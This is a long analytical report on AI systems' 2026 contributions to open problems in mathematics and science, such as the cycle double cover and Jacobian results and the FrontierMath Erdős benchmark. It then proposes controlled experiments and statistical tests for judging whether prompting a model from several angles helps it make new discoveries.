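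Combining two models solved more theorems than using either alone. The scaffold solved 55.0% of the theorems with Gemini 3.7 Flash and almost the same share with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two runs failed on different sets. At least one run succeeded on 77.3%. The script had Gemini 3.7 Flash criticise Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof eight times and submitted that proof only if Flash accepted it at least five times, which raised the score to 71.0%.

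The scaffold also contributed to five new research results. One concerns a method that summarises a large table with a sample of its rows. Woodruff and a colleague had proved that the sample needs to grow by a factor of at most (1/ε)^p, where ε is the permitted error and p is a number above 2. The new proof lowers this bound to (1/ε)². For an error of 0.1 and p = 4, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. The advance is a better analysis of the same sampling rule, on a question that one of the scaffold's designers knew very well.

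Lin and colleagues also report that when most of the scaffold's strategies are variants of one idea, the calls that combine them can drop a rarer idea before it is explored. In a few unsystematic trials, they grouped strategies by central idea and developed each group separately, which seemed to preserve the rarer ideas.

### Sixty-four agents on one conjecture

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and this case has the most explicit instructions for searching from several angles. A network has a cycle double cover if one can choose closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, the loops around the four faces form a cover, because each edge borders exactly two faces. An edge that is the only link between two parts of a network lies on no loop, so a network with such a "bridge" can't have a cover.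 The conjecture, about 50 years old, was that every other network has one.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* gives the full text the model received. The model could run up to 64 copies of itself, called agents, and was told to start with very different formulations. It had to group the agents by mathematical idea, not wording, and reassign some whenever too many were working on one idea. Most agents weren't to be told which approach was the favourite. The model had to mark an approach as blocked if it depended on a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture, and could reopen it only for a new mechanism. Other agents had to look for flaws in every candidate proof. Agents could exchange ideas only after developing them separately. This delay guards against the loss of variety that Land saw when models worked from earlier answers.

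The prompt also told the model to assume that a proof existed, to accept no partial result and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credits the success to telling the model not to give up. But this encouragement is a small part of the prompt, and the published text can't show whether it mattered more than the 64 agents or the rules about variety.

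The agents were told to assume that a proof existed. This was a valuable hint, worth at least one bit on Gowers's measure, and it saved them from looking for counterexamples. The same instruction would have misled a model working on the unit distance problem, where most experts believed the false answer. A scaffold for open problems would have to look for both a proof and a counterexample.

Mathematicians soon rewrote the proof. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) is one exposition, and *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) is another. The second turns the question into a system of equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If such a system has no solution, some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. For example, x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1 can't all hold, because each letter appears twice on the left and cancels, while the right sides add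 up to 1. The proof assumes that a network without bridges has no cover, examines the equations that would add up to 0 = 1, and reaches a contradiction. This is a standard tool, which suggests that the proof combines existing ideas in a new way rather than introducing a new concept.

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* names the people who posed the question and some who had proved special cases. Bloom praised the proof but, as The Decoder reports, criticised its lack of citations. Without citations, readers can't easily tell which ideas the model took from the literature and which it came up with itself.

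A preprint from the same month, *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (2026), claims a different proof, made with Codex. The author supplied the angle by writing a four-stage strategy, had Codex apply it to open problems related to the conjecture, and then asked Codex to find the missing steps in its own proofs.

### From lists of numbers to an argument

For another result of July 2026, a change of representation made a visible difference. Take a set of whole numbers A and write A + A for all the sums of two of its members and A − A for all the differences. There are usually more differences than sums, because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 but 3 − 5 does not equal 5 − 3. Some sets are exceptions. One with eight members, found by John Conway, has 26 sums and 25 differences. Mathematicians measure this with

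C(A) = log(|A + A| / |A|) / log(|A − A| / |A|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of members. Conway's set gives log(26/8) / log(25/8), or about 1.034. Theory had long ruled out values above 2, but nobody knew whether a set could come close.

Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, list what people and AI systems had achieved:

| Method | Best value of C(A) |
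|---|---|
| Freiman and Pigarev, 1973 | 1.0598 |
| Penman and Wells, 2013 | 1.1259 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 1.1219 |
| SimpleTES, 2026 | 1.1449 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1.1133 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 and human guidance, 2026 | 1.2851 |
| Hyra, 2026 | approaches 2 |

The researchers who used AlphaEvolve presented its set as an improvement because they compared it with the 1973 value, but the 2013 construction was already slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. An exact score doesn't show whether someone has missed earlier work.

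Hyra is a research agent from the Chinese company Tencent that runs on Tencent's Hy3 model. At first, Lin and Li had it improve sets that a program listed number by number, which raised the value from about 1.14 to 1.21. The computer's memory limited the size of these sets. Lin and Li then let the agents describe constructions and supporting arguments in words, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol as judge. After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced the construction behind the final proof.

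The new sets are far too large to list. By the formula in the paper, the first one guaranteed to exceed 1.21 has more than 10^190 members. The construction starts from the six digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 on a clock with 12 hours. Their sums reach all 12 hours, but no two of them differ by 6. In numbers with many such digits, the sums still reach every possible value while the differences reach a shrinking share, only about 6% with 88 digits. The rest of the construction amplifies this gap with other known tools, including the Chinese remainder theorem.

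This result is strong evidence that a representation can prevent a system from finding a solution. It's weaker evidence that the new representation alone led to the success, because Lin and Li added a powerful judge at the same time. They used the judge only to guide the search, then checked the construction themselves and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the proof into Lean, a formal proof system. The result combined known pieces in a new way.

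A result on a different problem about sums and differences gives some support to the loop's storage step. The bound in this problem was 11/6 (about 1.8333) in 1999, and *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) lowers it to about 1.8263. The system, CASP, carries a record of what worked and what failed from one AI session to the next.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

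The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns rules that move every point (x, y, z) to a new point using polynomials, which are formulas built by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials must undo the rule, so two points could never land on the same spot.

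Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 19 July 2026, and METR credits it to him and Claude Fable together. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which can be checked by hand. The Jacobian conjecture remains open for two variables.

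The first published accounts describe the answer in much more detail than the search. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reprints a comment that traces that summer's results to "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final". If this refers to Alpöge, whose announcement came on the day of the final, it fits Goedecke's account of persistent users. The comment doesn't show how many angles the model tried.

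Without that record, the grade of novelty is also uncertain. The formulas could have come from a routine search or from a real insight into the problem. People supplied an explanation within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric account on 23 July, in which the rule sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Van den Essen, who had written a book on the subject, then worked out a simpler route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

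### Results in bulk

Companies soon began to announce results in batches. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, which it had not yet released. All ten came with Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none had been peer reviewed. Mathematicians still had to check that the formal statements matched the open problems.

OpenAI had reason to be careful because in October 2025 one of its vice presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it doesn't count as a new solution of any grade.

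The ten results also weaken the case for a special scaffold. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports Alpöge's claim that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi reports that two public models proved one of the ten in ordinary chat, showing that there are infinite groups that finite permutations can't approximate. He concludes that often the only barrier is asking the right question, much as Cowen suggested in 2023.

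That conclusion needs qualifying, because once a company has announced that ten particular problems can be solved, everybody knows which ten to ask about. Alpöge also works for a competitor, and nobody has published a full comparison under equal conditions.

In October 2026 OpenAI added 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians will need a long time to judge so many, but they have already begun to build on the company's other preprints. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) uses a preprint from September, which gives an argument that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. Claude, another company's model, noticed that part of the argument from OpenAI's model also works for one colour at a time.

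### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

The nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof knew that failed attempts were missing from the record. Melanie Matchett Wood wrote that the success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but that nobody had a reason to bring them together.

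In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report some of the missing failures. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his site for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test, allows one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of 68 problems (3%). At the full budget, that is about $10,000 per solution. With only two successes, the estimate is rough, and the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

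By about the end of October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems. All 17 solutions came after the tested models' latest published training dates, so they can't have leaked into those models' training. The difference between two and 17 doesn't measure what a better scaffold would add, because the other solvers could spend more money, try repeatedly, use newer models or work with experts. Many of them also didn't need to write in Lean, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes as an extra burden on the systems. The announcement also criticizes companies for disclosing little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

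### Beyond mathematics

In a note of 14 August 2026, METR avoided some of these problems by ignoring individual announcements and looking for a change in the overall pace of discovery. It used public records that AI agents had collected and that it had partly audited.

The clearest change is in software security. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 9 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those 39. The extra flaws aren't all serious. Of the 15 cURL reports with an AI label, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the 21 others. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly than the number reported.

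The prompts were simple here too. Anthropic says it ran Claude Mythos Preview inside its coding scaffold and asked for little more than a security vulnerability in a given program. Many such discoveries are probably new instances of a familiar type of mistake, found in code that nobody had examined closely enough, and little is lost when an attempt fails.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, although more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. On five well-known lists of open problems, AI contributed to three solutions in 2026, including the Jacobian counterexample and one of Astra's ten. METR calls this weak evidence.

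Optimisation showed no such change. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, five improvements were credited to AI, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR suggests that software security may differ because people have spent more on finding vulnerabilities.

Open-ended research has fewer convincing examples. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Si and colleagues found something similar when people carried out a model's ideas.

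Credit for one discovery in biology is in dispute. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, an important part of the discovery was in the model's context rather than its stored knowledge.

### Two sceptical arguments

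The historian Dan Cohen argued in February 2026 that AI was good at a limited kind of research. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (2026), he uses the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the inlets. The question led to a new branch of geometry, and Cohen doubts that a model trained on everything written before 1967 would have come up with it.

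The later mathematical results don't refute him. Erdős and others had posed the questions, sometimes decades earlier, and none of the solutions described here clearly introduces a new concept. The systems did have to form smaller questions along the way, such as whether a sequence of growing number fields would work where a single field failed. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

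Cole Wyeth had more basic doubts. In 2025 he argued that language models had produced no new insights, which led Demski to ask for examples. As Demski summarised it, Wyeth thought models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do original research. The replies to Demski didn't persuade Wyeth. He thought the mathematical example merely filled in a step that the researchers could have done themselves, and he suspected that models suggest many ideas and people hear only about those that work. He added that a large number of cases would convince him.

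The unit distance proof is hard to reconcile with Wyeth's position as Demski described it. Gowers would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Wyeth's suspicion about hidden failures has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems. Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought the useful question was whether models could produce and recognise insights as often as human scientists do. The run on the 68 problems can't settle that, because it didn't compare the model with experts given 72 hours per problem. Such experts would probably have solved very few of them too.

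## What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would give one strong model the same new problems and the same budget several times, changing only the angles. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The comparisons with equal budgets so far used puzzles and exam questions, or very few problems. METR lists several reasons why discovery tests are hard to interpret: people choose the problems, the training text may contain the answers, results improve with more computing, and it is often unclear whether the model, the scaffold or a human expert did the important work. Researchers can control for most of these factors if they plan for them.

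### Five ways to spend the same budget

The experiment needs about 100 problems with an exact checker, so that a poor model judge can't spoil the results. The same model attempts every problem under five conditions:

| Condition | What the script does with the budget |
|---|---|
| One long attempt | Keeps a single attempt going and tells the model to continue if it stops early |
| Repeated sampling | Sends the same plain prompt in many separate calls |
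| Relevant angles | Has the model choose angles for the problem, then asks from each one |
| Irrelevant angles | Asks from the angles that the model chose for a different problem |
| Expert angles | Asks from angles that a human specialist chose |

The irrelevant angles come from another problem's list, so they have the same style as the relevant ones and lead to the same number of calls. Random text would be a worse control because the model might ignore it, as Goedecke's models ignored the poetry he gave them, and the condition would then amount to repeated sampling.

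The specialists must write their angles before they see any of the model's attempts, and they must not know a solution. Even then, a long, detailed angle could supply much of the solution. Picking angles from a fixed menu would limit how much help they give. On Gowers's measure, one pick from a menu of 1,024 conveys at most 10 bits of hints, while a free-form paragraph could convey hundreds.

The script switches off web search and supplies no documents, so the model has to draw its facts and methods from stored knowledge. The model may run code if it can do so in every condition. All five prompts also need the same instruction to persist, because persistence alone may explain some of the 2026 results. The calls that choose the angles count towards the budget. At the $300 per problem that Epoch AI allowed in its run on Erdős problems, the experiment would cost up to $150,000, plus the specialists'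 time.

Even if relevant angles performed better, that alone wouldn't show that they brought out unused knowledge, since they might just make the model check its work more carefully. The logs can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a solution depends on a certain lemma, which the model can state when asked for it by name. If the lemma came up in none of 200 plain attempts but in 15 of 200 attempts from one angle, the angle very probably helped bring it out, because the true rate for plain attempts is unlikely to be above 1.5%.

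The results could follow several patterns:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Relevant angles win, and irrelevant ones do about as well as repeated sampling | The content of an angle matters, as the proposal predicts |
| Relevant and irrelevant angles both beat repeated sampling by a similar amount | Any source of variety helps, so the script needn't choose its angles carefully |
| Only the expert's angles win | The model has the knowledge, but the script can't find the right questions |
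| One long attempt does at least as well as relevant angles | The model finds its own angles while it thinks |
| Repeated sampling beats relevant angles | The obvious approach works, and the script wastes calls on worse ones |
| All five conditions solve many problems, and about equally many | Angles add little for this model on these problems |
| No condition solves more than a few | The problems are too hard to show a difference |

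The pattern may depend on the model. Repeating the experiment with an older model would show whether giving a model different angles helps less as models learn to vary their approach on their own.

### How many problems a test needs

Every condition faces the same problems, so researchers can compare two conditions problem by problem. Problems that both conditions solve, or both miss, don't show which is better. If the two are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves any remaining problem.

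Suppose the multi-angle script solves five problems that plain sampling misses and loses none. Five fair coins all land on the same side with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

where the factor of 2 allows for a clean sweep by either method. This is the two-sided exact test. Researchers usually ask for a value below 0.05, so five to none just misses. Six to none gives 0.031 and passes. A single loss raises the requirement, because seven to one gives 0.070 and eight to one gives 0.039.

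A test set on which few problems are solved can rarely settle the question. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems. A script that searched from several angles and also solved those two would have to solve at least six more, for a total of eight, for the improvement to be statistically significant. Suppose searching from several angles tripled the success rate, from 3% to 9%, and never missed a problem the model solved without it. A run on 68 problems would still show a significant improvement only about 22% of the time, and researchers would need roughly 130 problems to have an 80% chance of showing one.

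Easier problems give much more information. If the script gains 25 problems out of 100 and loses five, the test gives p = 0.0003. A useful set therefore contains many problems that the model sometimes solves. But such problems are less like the open questions people care about, so a second, harder set would be needed to check whether the advantage carries over.

Five conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons. If all ten were independent and no condition was better than another, at least one comparison would have a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison, relevant angles against repeated sampling, before they run anything. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its repository contains the preregistered plans, the raw prompts and responses, the verdicts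 of two judges and the records of a human audit.

### A fair comparison with people

Testing the claim that the loop matches a human expert requires a comparison group of specialists in each problem's field who haven't worked on that problem before. Each problem needs several specialists, since one person can have a bad week or happen to know the right trick.

Comparing a model with a specialist at equal cost is a very different test from comparing them at equal hours. Epoch AI allowed $300 and 72 hours per problem. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, $300 pays for three hours, barely enough to understand a hard problem, while 72 hours cost $7,200. A company deciding whom to pay would match cost. The claim here is about equal time and information, so its test should match hours and report the cost separately.

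The information available to the model and the specialists is harder to match. Even without web access, the model has been trained on more text than a person could read, so specialists without books would be at a disadvantage. They should have an offline library with nothing newer than the model's training text, and no AI tools. Half of them could also receive the list of relevant angles. Gick and Holyoak's students did much better after a hint to use what they had read, and a list might help experts similarly.

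Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the loop matches people. Suppose specialists solve 40 of 100 problems and the loop solves 38, with 20 problems solved only by the specialists and 18 only by the loop. The loop scores two points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points worse to 10 points better. Narrowing that to five points either side would take about 580 problems at the same rate of disagreement. Few research groups could pay specialists for 72 hours on each of 580 problems, so a human comparison will probably use shorter problems or accept a wide margin of error.

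### Checking that a solution is new

Thomas Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know yet. The publication date is only a rough guide to what the model could have seen, because people often discuss a result in talks and preprints first. The model's knowledge cutoff is uncertain too. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that developers' stated cutoff dates can differ from the effective ones. Problems written after training ended are safer, although an author may unknowingly reuse an old one.

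Each solution also needs a literature search that covers the central idea as well as the wording of the problem, because another field may have solved the same problem under a different name. Specialists in both fields should search independently, without knowing which condition produced the solution, and then grade it as a new instance, combination or concept.

Automatic measures can't replace them. Lu and colleagues tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't appear on the web. It separated human stories from model-written ones quite well, but accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71 on average. Scientists often describe new ideas in standard phrases, which don't raise the score.

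Specialists will disagree as well. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining a few known facts, and that researchers judge whether a result is interesting partly by taste and fashion. Praise for a solution doesn't settle its grade either, because even a very elegant proof can lack a new concept. According to Mo Putera, the mathematician Jared Lichtman said a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

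It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the model deserves credit for a result. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity from November 2026. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it, but the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory is correct, the finished paper doesn't show who had the main idea. An auditor would need the complete log, including the unsuccessful prompts.

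### Models that have never read the answer

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to use a model that learned only from old texts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably work, especially when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly.

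Several groups have trained language models from scratch on historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913.

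The results on new ideas are modest so far. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understood inverse functions, but in this report's terms the decoder is at most a new instance.

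Later information leaks into these models. The model talkie can state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that Germany was divided after the Second World War. TypewriterLM gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's leaks to their date filter, which used the year a journal began and so let through later volumes of old journals.

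Modern models can also introduce later ideas when they help train historical models. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues restricted each of TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely to words from the historical passage it was based on. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate version of another historical model, GPT-1900, made because the standard version had been trained on some text from after 1900.

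Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking about 1,744 historical events. Under a lenient standard, the chat version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine out of 1,025. Even a low average rate of leakage could spoil a rediscovery test, because one leaked encyclopedia article on relativity could produce a false success. A quiz about political events would probably not detect that leak.

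Failures are even harder to interpret, because the models are weak. talkie's chat version correctly recalled only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's best version recalled 6.2%. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Errors in the scanned training text are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

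Researchers could give the modern twin the same physics questions. If it can't explain relativity even after reading about it, we can't infer anything about invention from talkie's failure to invent relativity. Better scans of old text will help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than those that solved open problems in 2026, so a clean test of those abilities with historical text may never be possible.

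General relativity may also be an unusually hard test case. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Newton's physics fitted almost all the data Einstein had, and astronomers explained the small error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a system that learns by reducing its errors would also have proposed a planet. He accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks forming those assumptions is the hard part.

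His argument suggests a test with three groups of runs. The first would get all of Einstein's assumptions, the second a single hint, such as that a person in free fall feels no weight, and the third only the physics of 1911. If the model succeeds with the hint and fails without it, a script that can find the hint would be enough. If it needs all the assumptions, asking it better questions about the physics it already knows probably won't be enough.

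### Removing one concept

Training only on old text removes everything written after a date. In the comments on his 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen described a more selective test. Researchers would delete everything about angular momentum from the training text but keep the text about ordinary momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions that need the missing concept. By contrast, he said a model could easily learn to use a made-up category, such as red things smaller than a microwave, but this wouldn't impress him.

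For example, suppose a planet moves at 30 kilometres per second at its closest point to its star, and at 15 at its farthest point, which is twice as far away. Distance times speed is the same at both points. This product also stays constant for a ball circling on a string when somebody pulls the string through a hole in a table and halves the circle's radius, because the ball then moves twice as fast. A model could work out each case from the forces alone. To pass, it would have to recognise that the same quantity stays constant in both cases and use it on a problem that looks different, such as a spinning skater.

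Tarleton expected a reasoning model to notice the quantity, and also proposed harder stages in which the model would need to add it up over several objects or integrate it. On reflection, Benson-Tilsen called his own example underspecified and confused. It was unclear whether the deletion should include the cross product and every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum.

The choice of what to delete from the training text affects what a success would mean. If Kepler's law of equal areas stays in, the model already has half the concept, but deleting it removes a step that people had. Researchers could train several small models, deleting more text for each one. They might remove only the name and the formula for the first, Kepler's law as well for the next, and all the later physics that depends on the concept for the last. They should also train a model with the same amount of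 unrelated text removed, to measure how much the smaller training set alone hurts performance. Students who haven't yet taken mechanics could attempt the same problems. The comparison isn't perfect, because they have ridden bicycles and spun on office chairs, but it would show whether the examples are enough for a person.

Deleting a concept from a model means retraining it, which is expensive. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, avoid that expense by rewriting famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. The model still has the discovery in its weights, though, so it may just recognise the puzzle. Researchers could instead test the model in an artificial world whose laws they invent. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such worlds and argues that failures would be informative too. If AI systems can find simple theories there but make no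 comparable advance in real physics, the reason may lie in physics rather than in the AI, for example because no simple and testable theory is left to find. The invented laws have to differ in kind from known ones, or the model will only need to fit familiar equations to new numbers.

### What should change someone's mind

RAND describes a good standard for a new concept, which is that people say "I get it now" once somebody explains it and can then build on it. Before the results arrive, both sides should agree on the size of the problem set, the margin that counts as a match, and standards like this one.

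| Claim | Should move a sceptic | Should move a believer |
|---|---|---|
| The loop solves some new problems | Relevant angles beat both repeated sampling and one long attempt at equal cost, then do so again on a second set of problems, and specialists find no earlier solutions | On two large sets with many solved problems, relevant angles do no better than repeated sampling |
| The loop matches an expert with the same time and information | On problems that neither side picked, the confidence interval rules out a shortfall larger than the agreed margin, including in a field without an exact checker | Specialists clearly solve more in the same hours, or the loop keeps up only when an expert supplies the angles |
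| The loop matches people on every grade of novelty | Models form several concepts that researchers removed from their training text and use them on problems nobody prepared for the purpose, or specialists adopt a model's concept and build on it | The loop equals experts on new instances and combinations, but repeatedly fails to form missing concepts that people form from the same examples |
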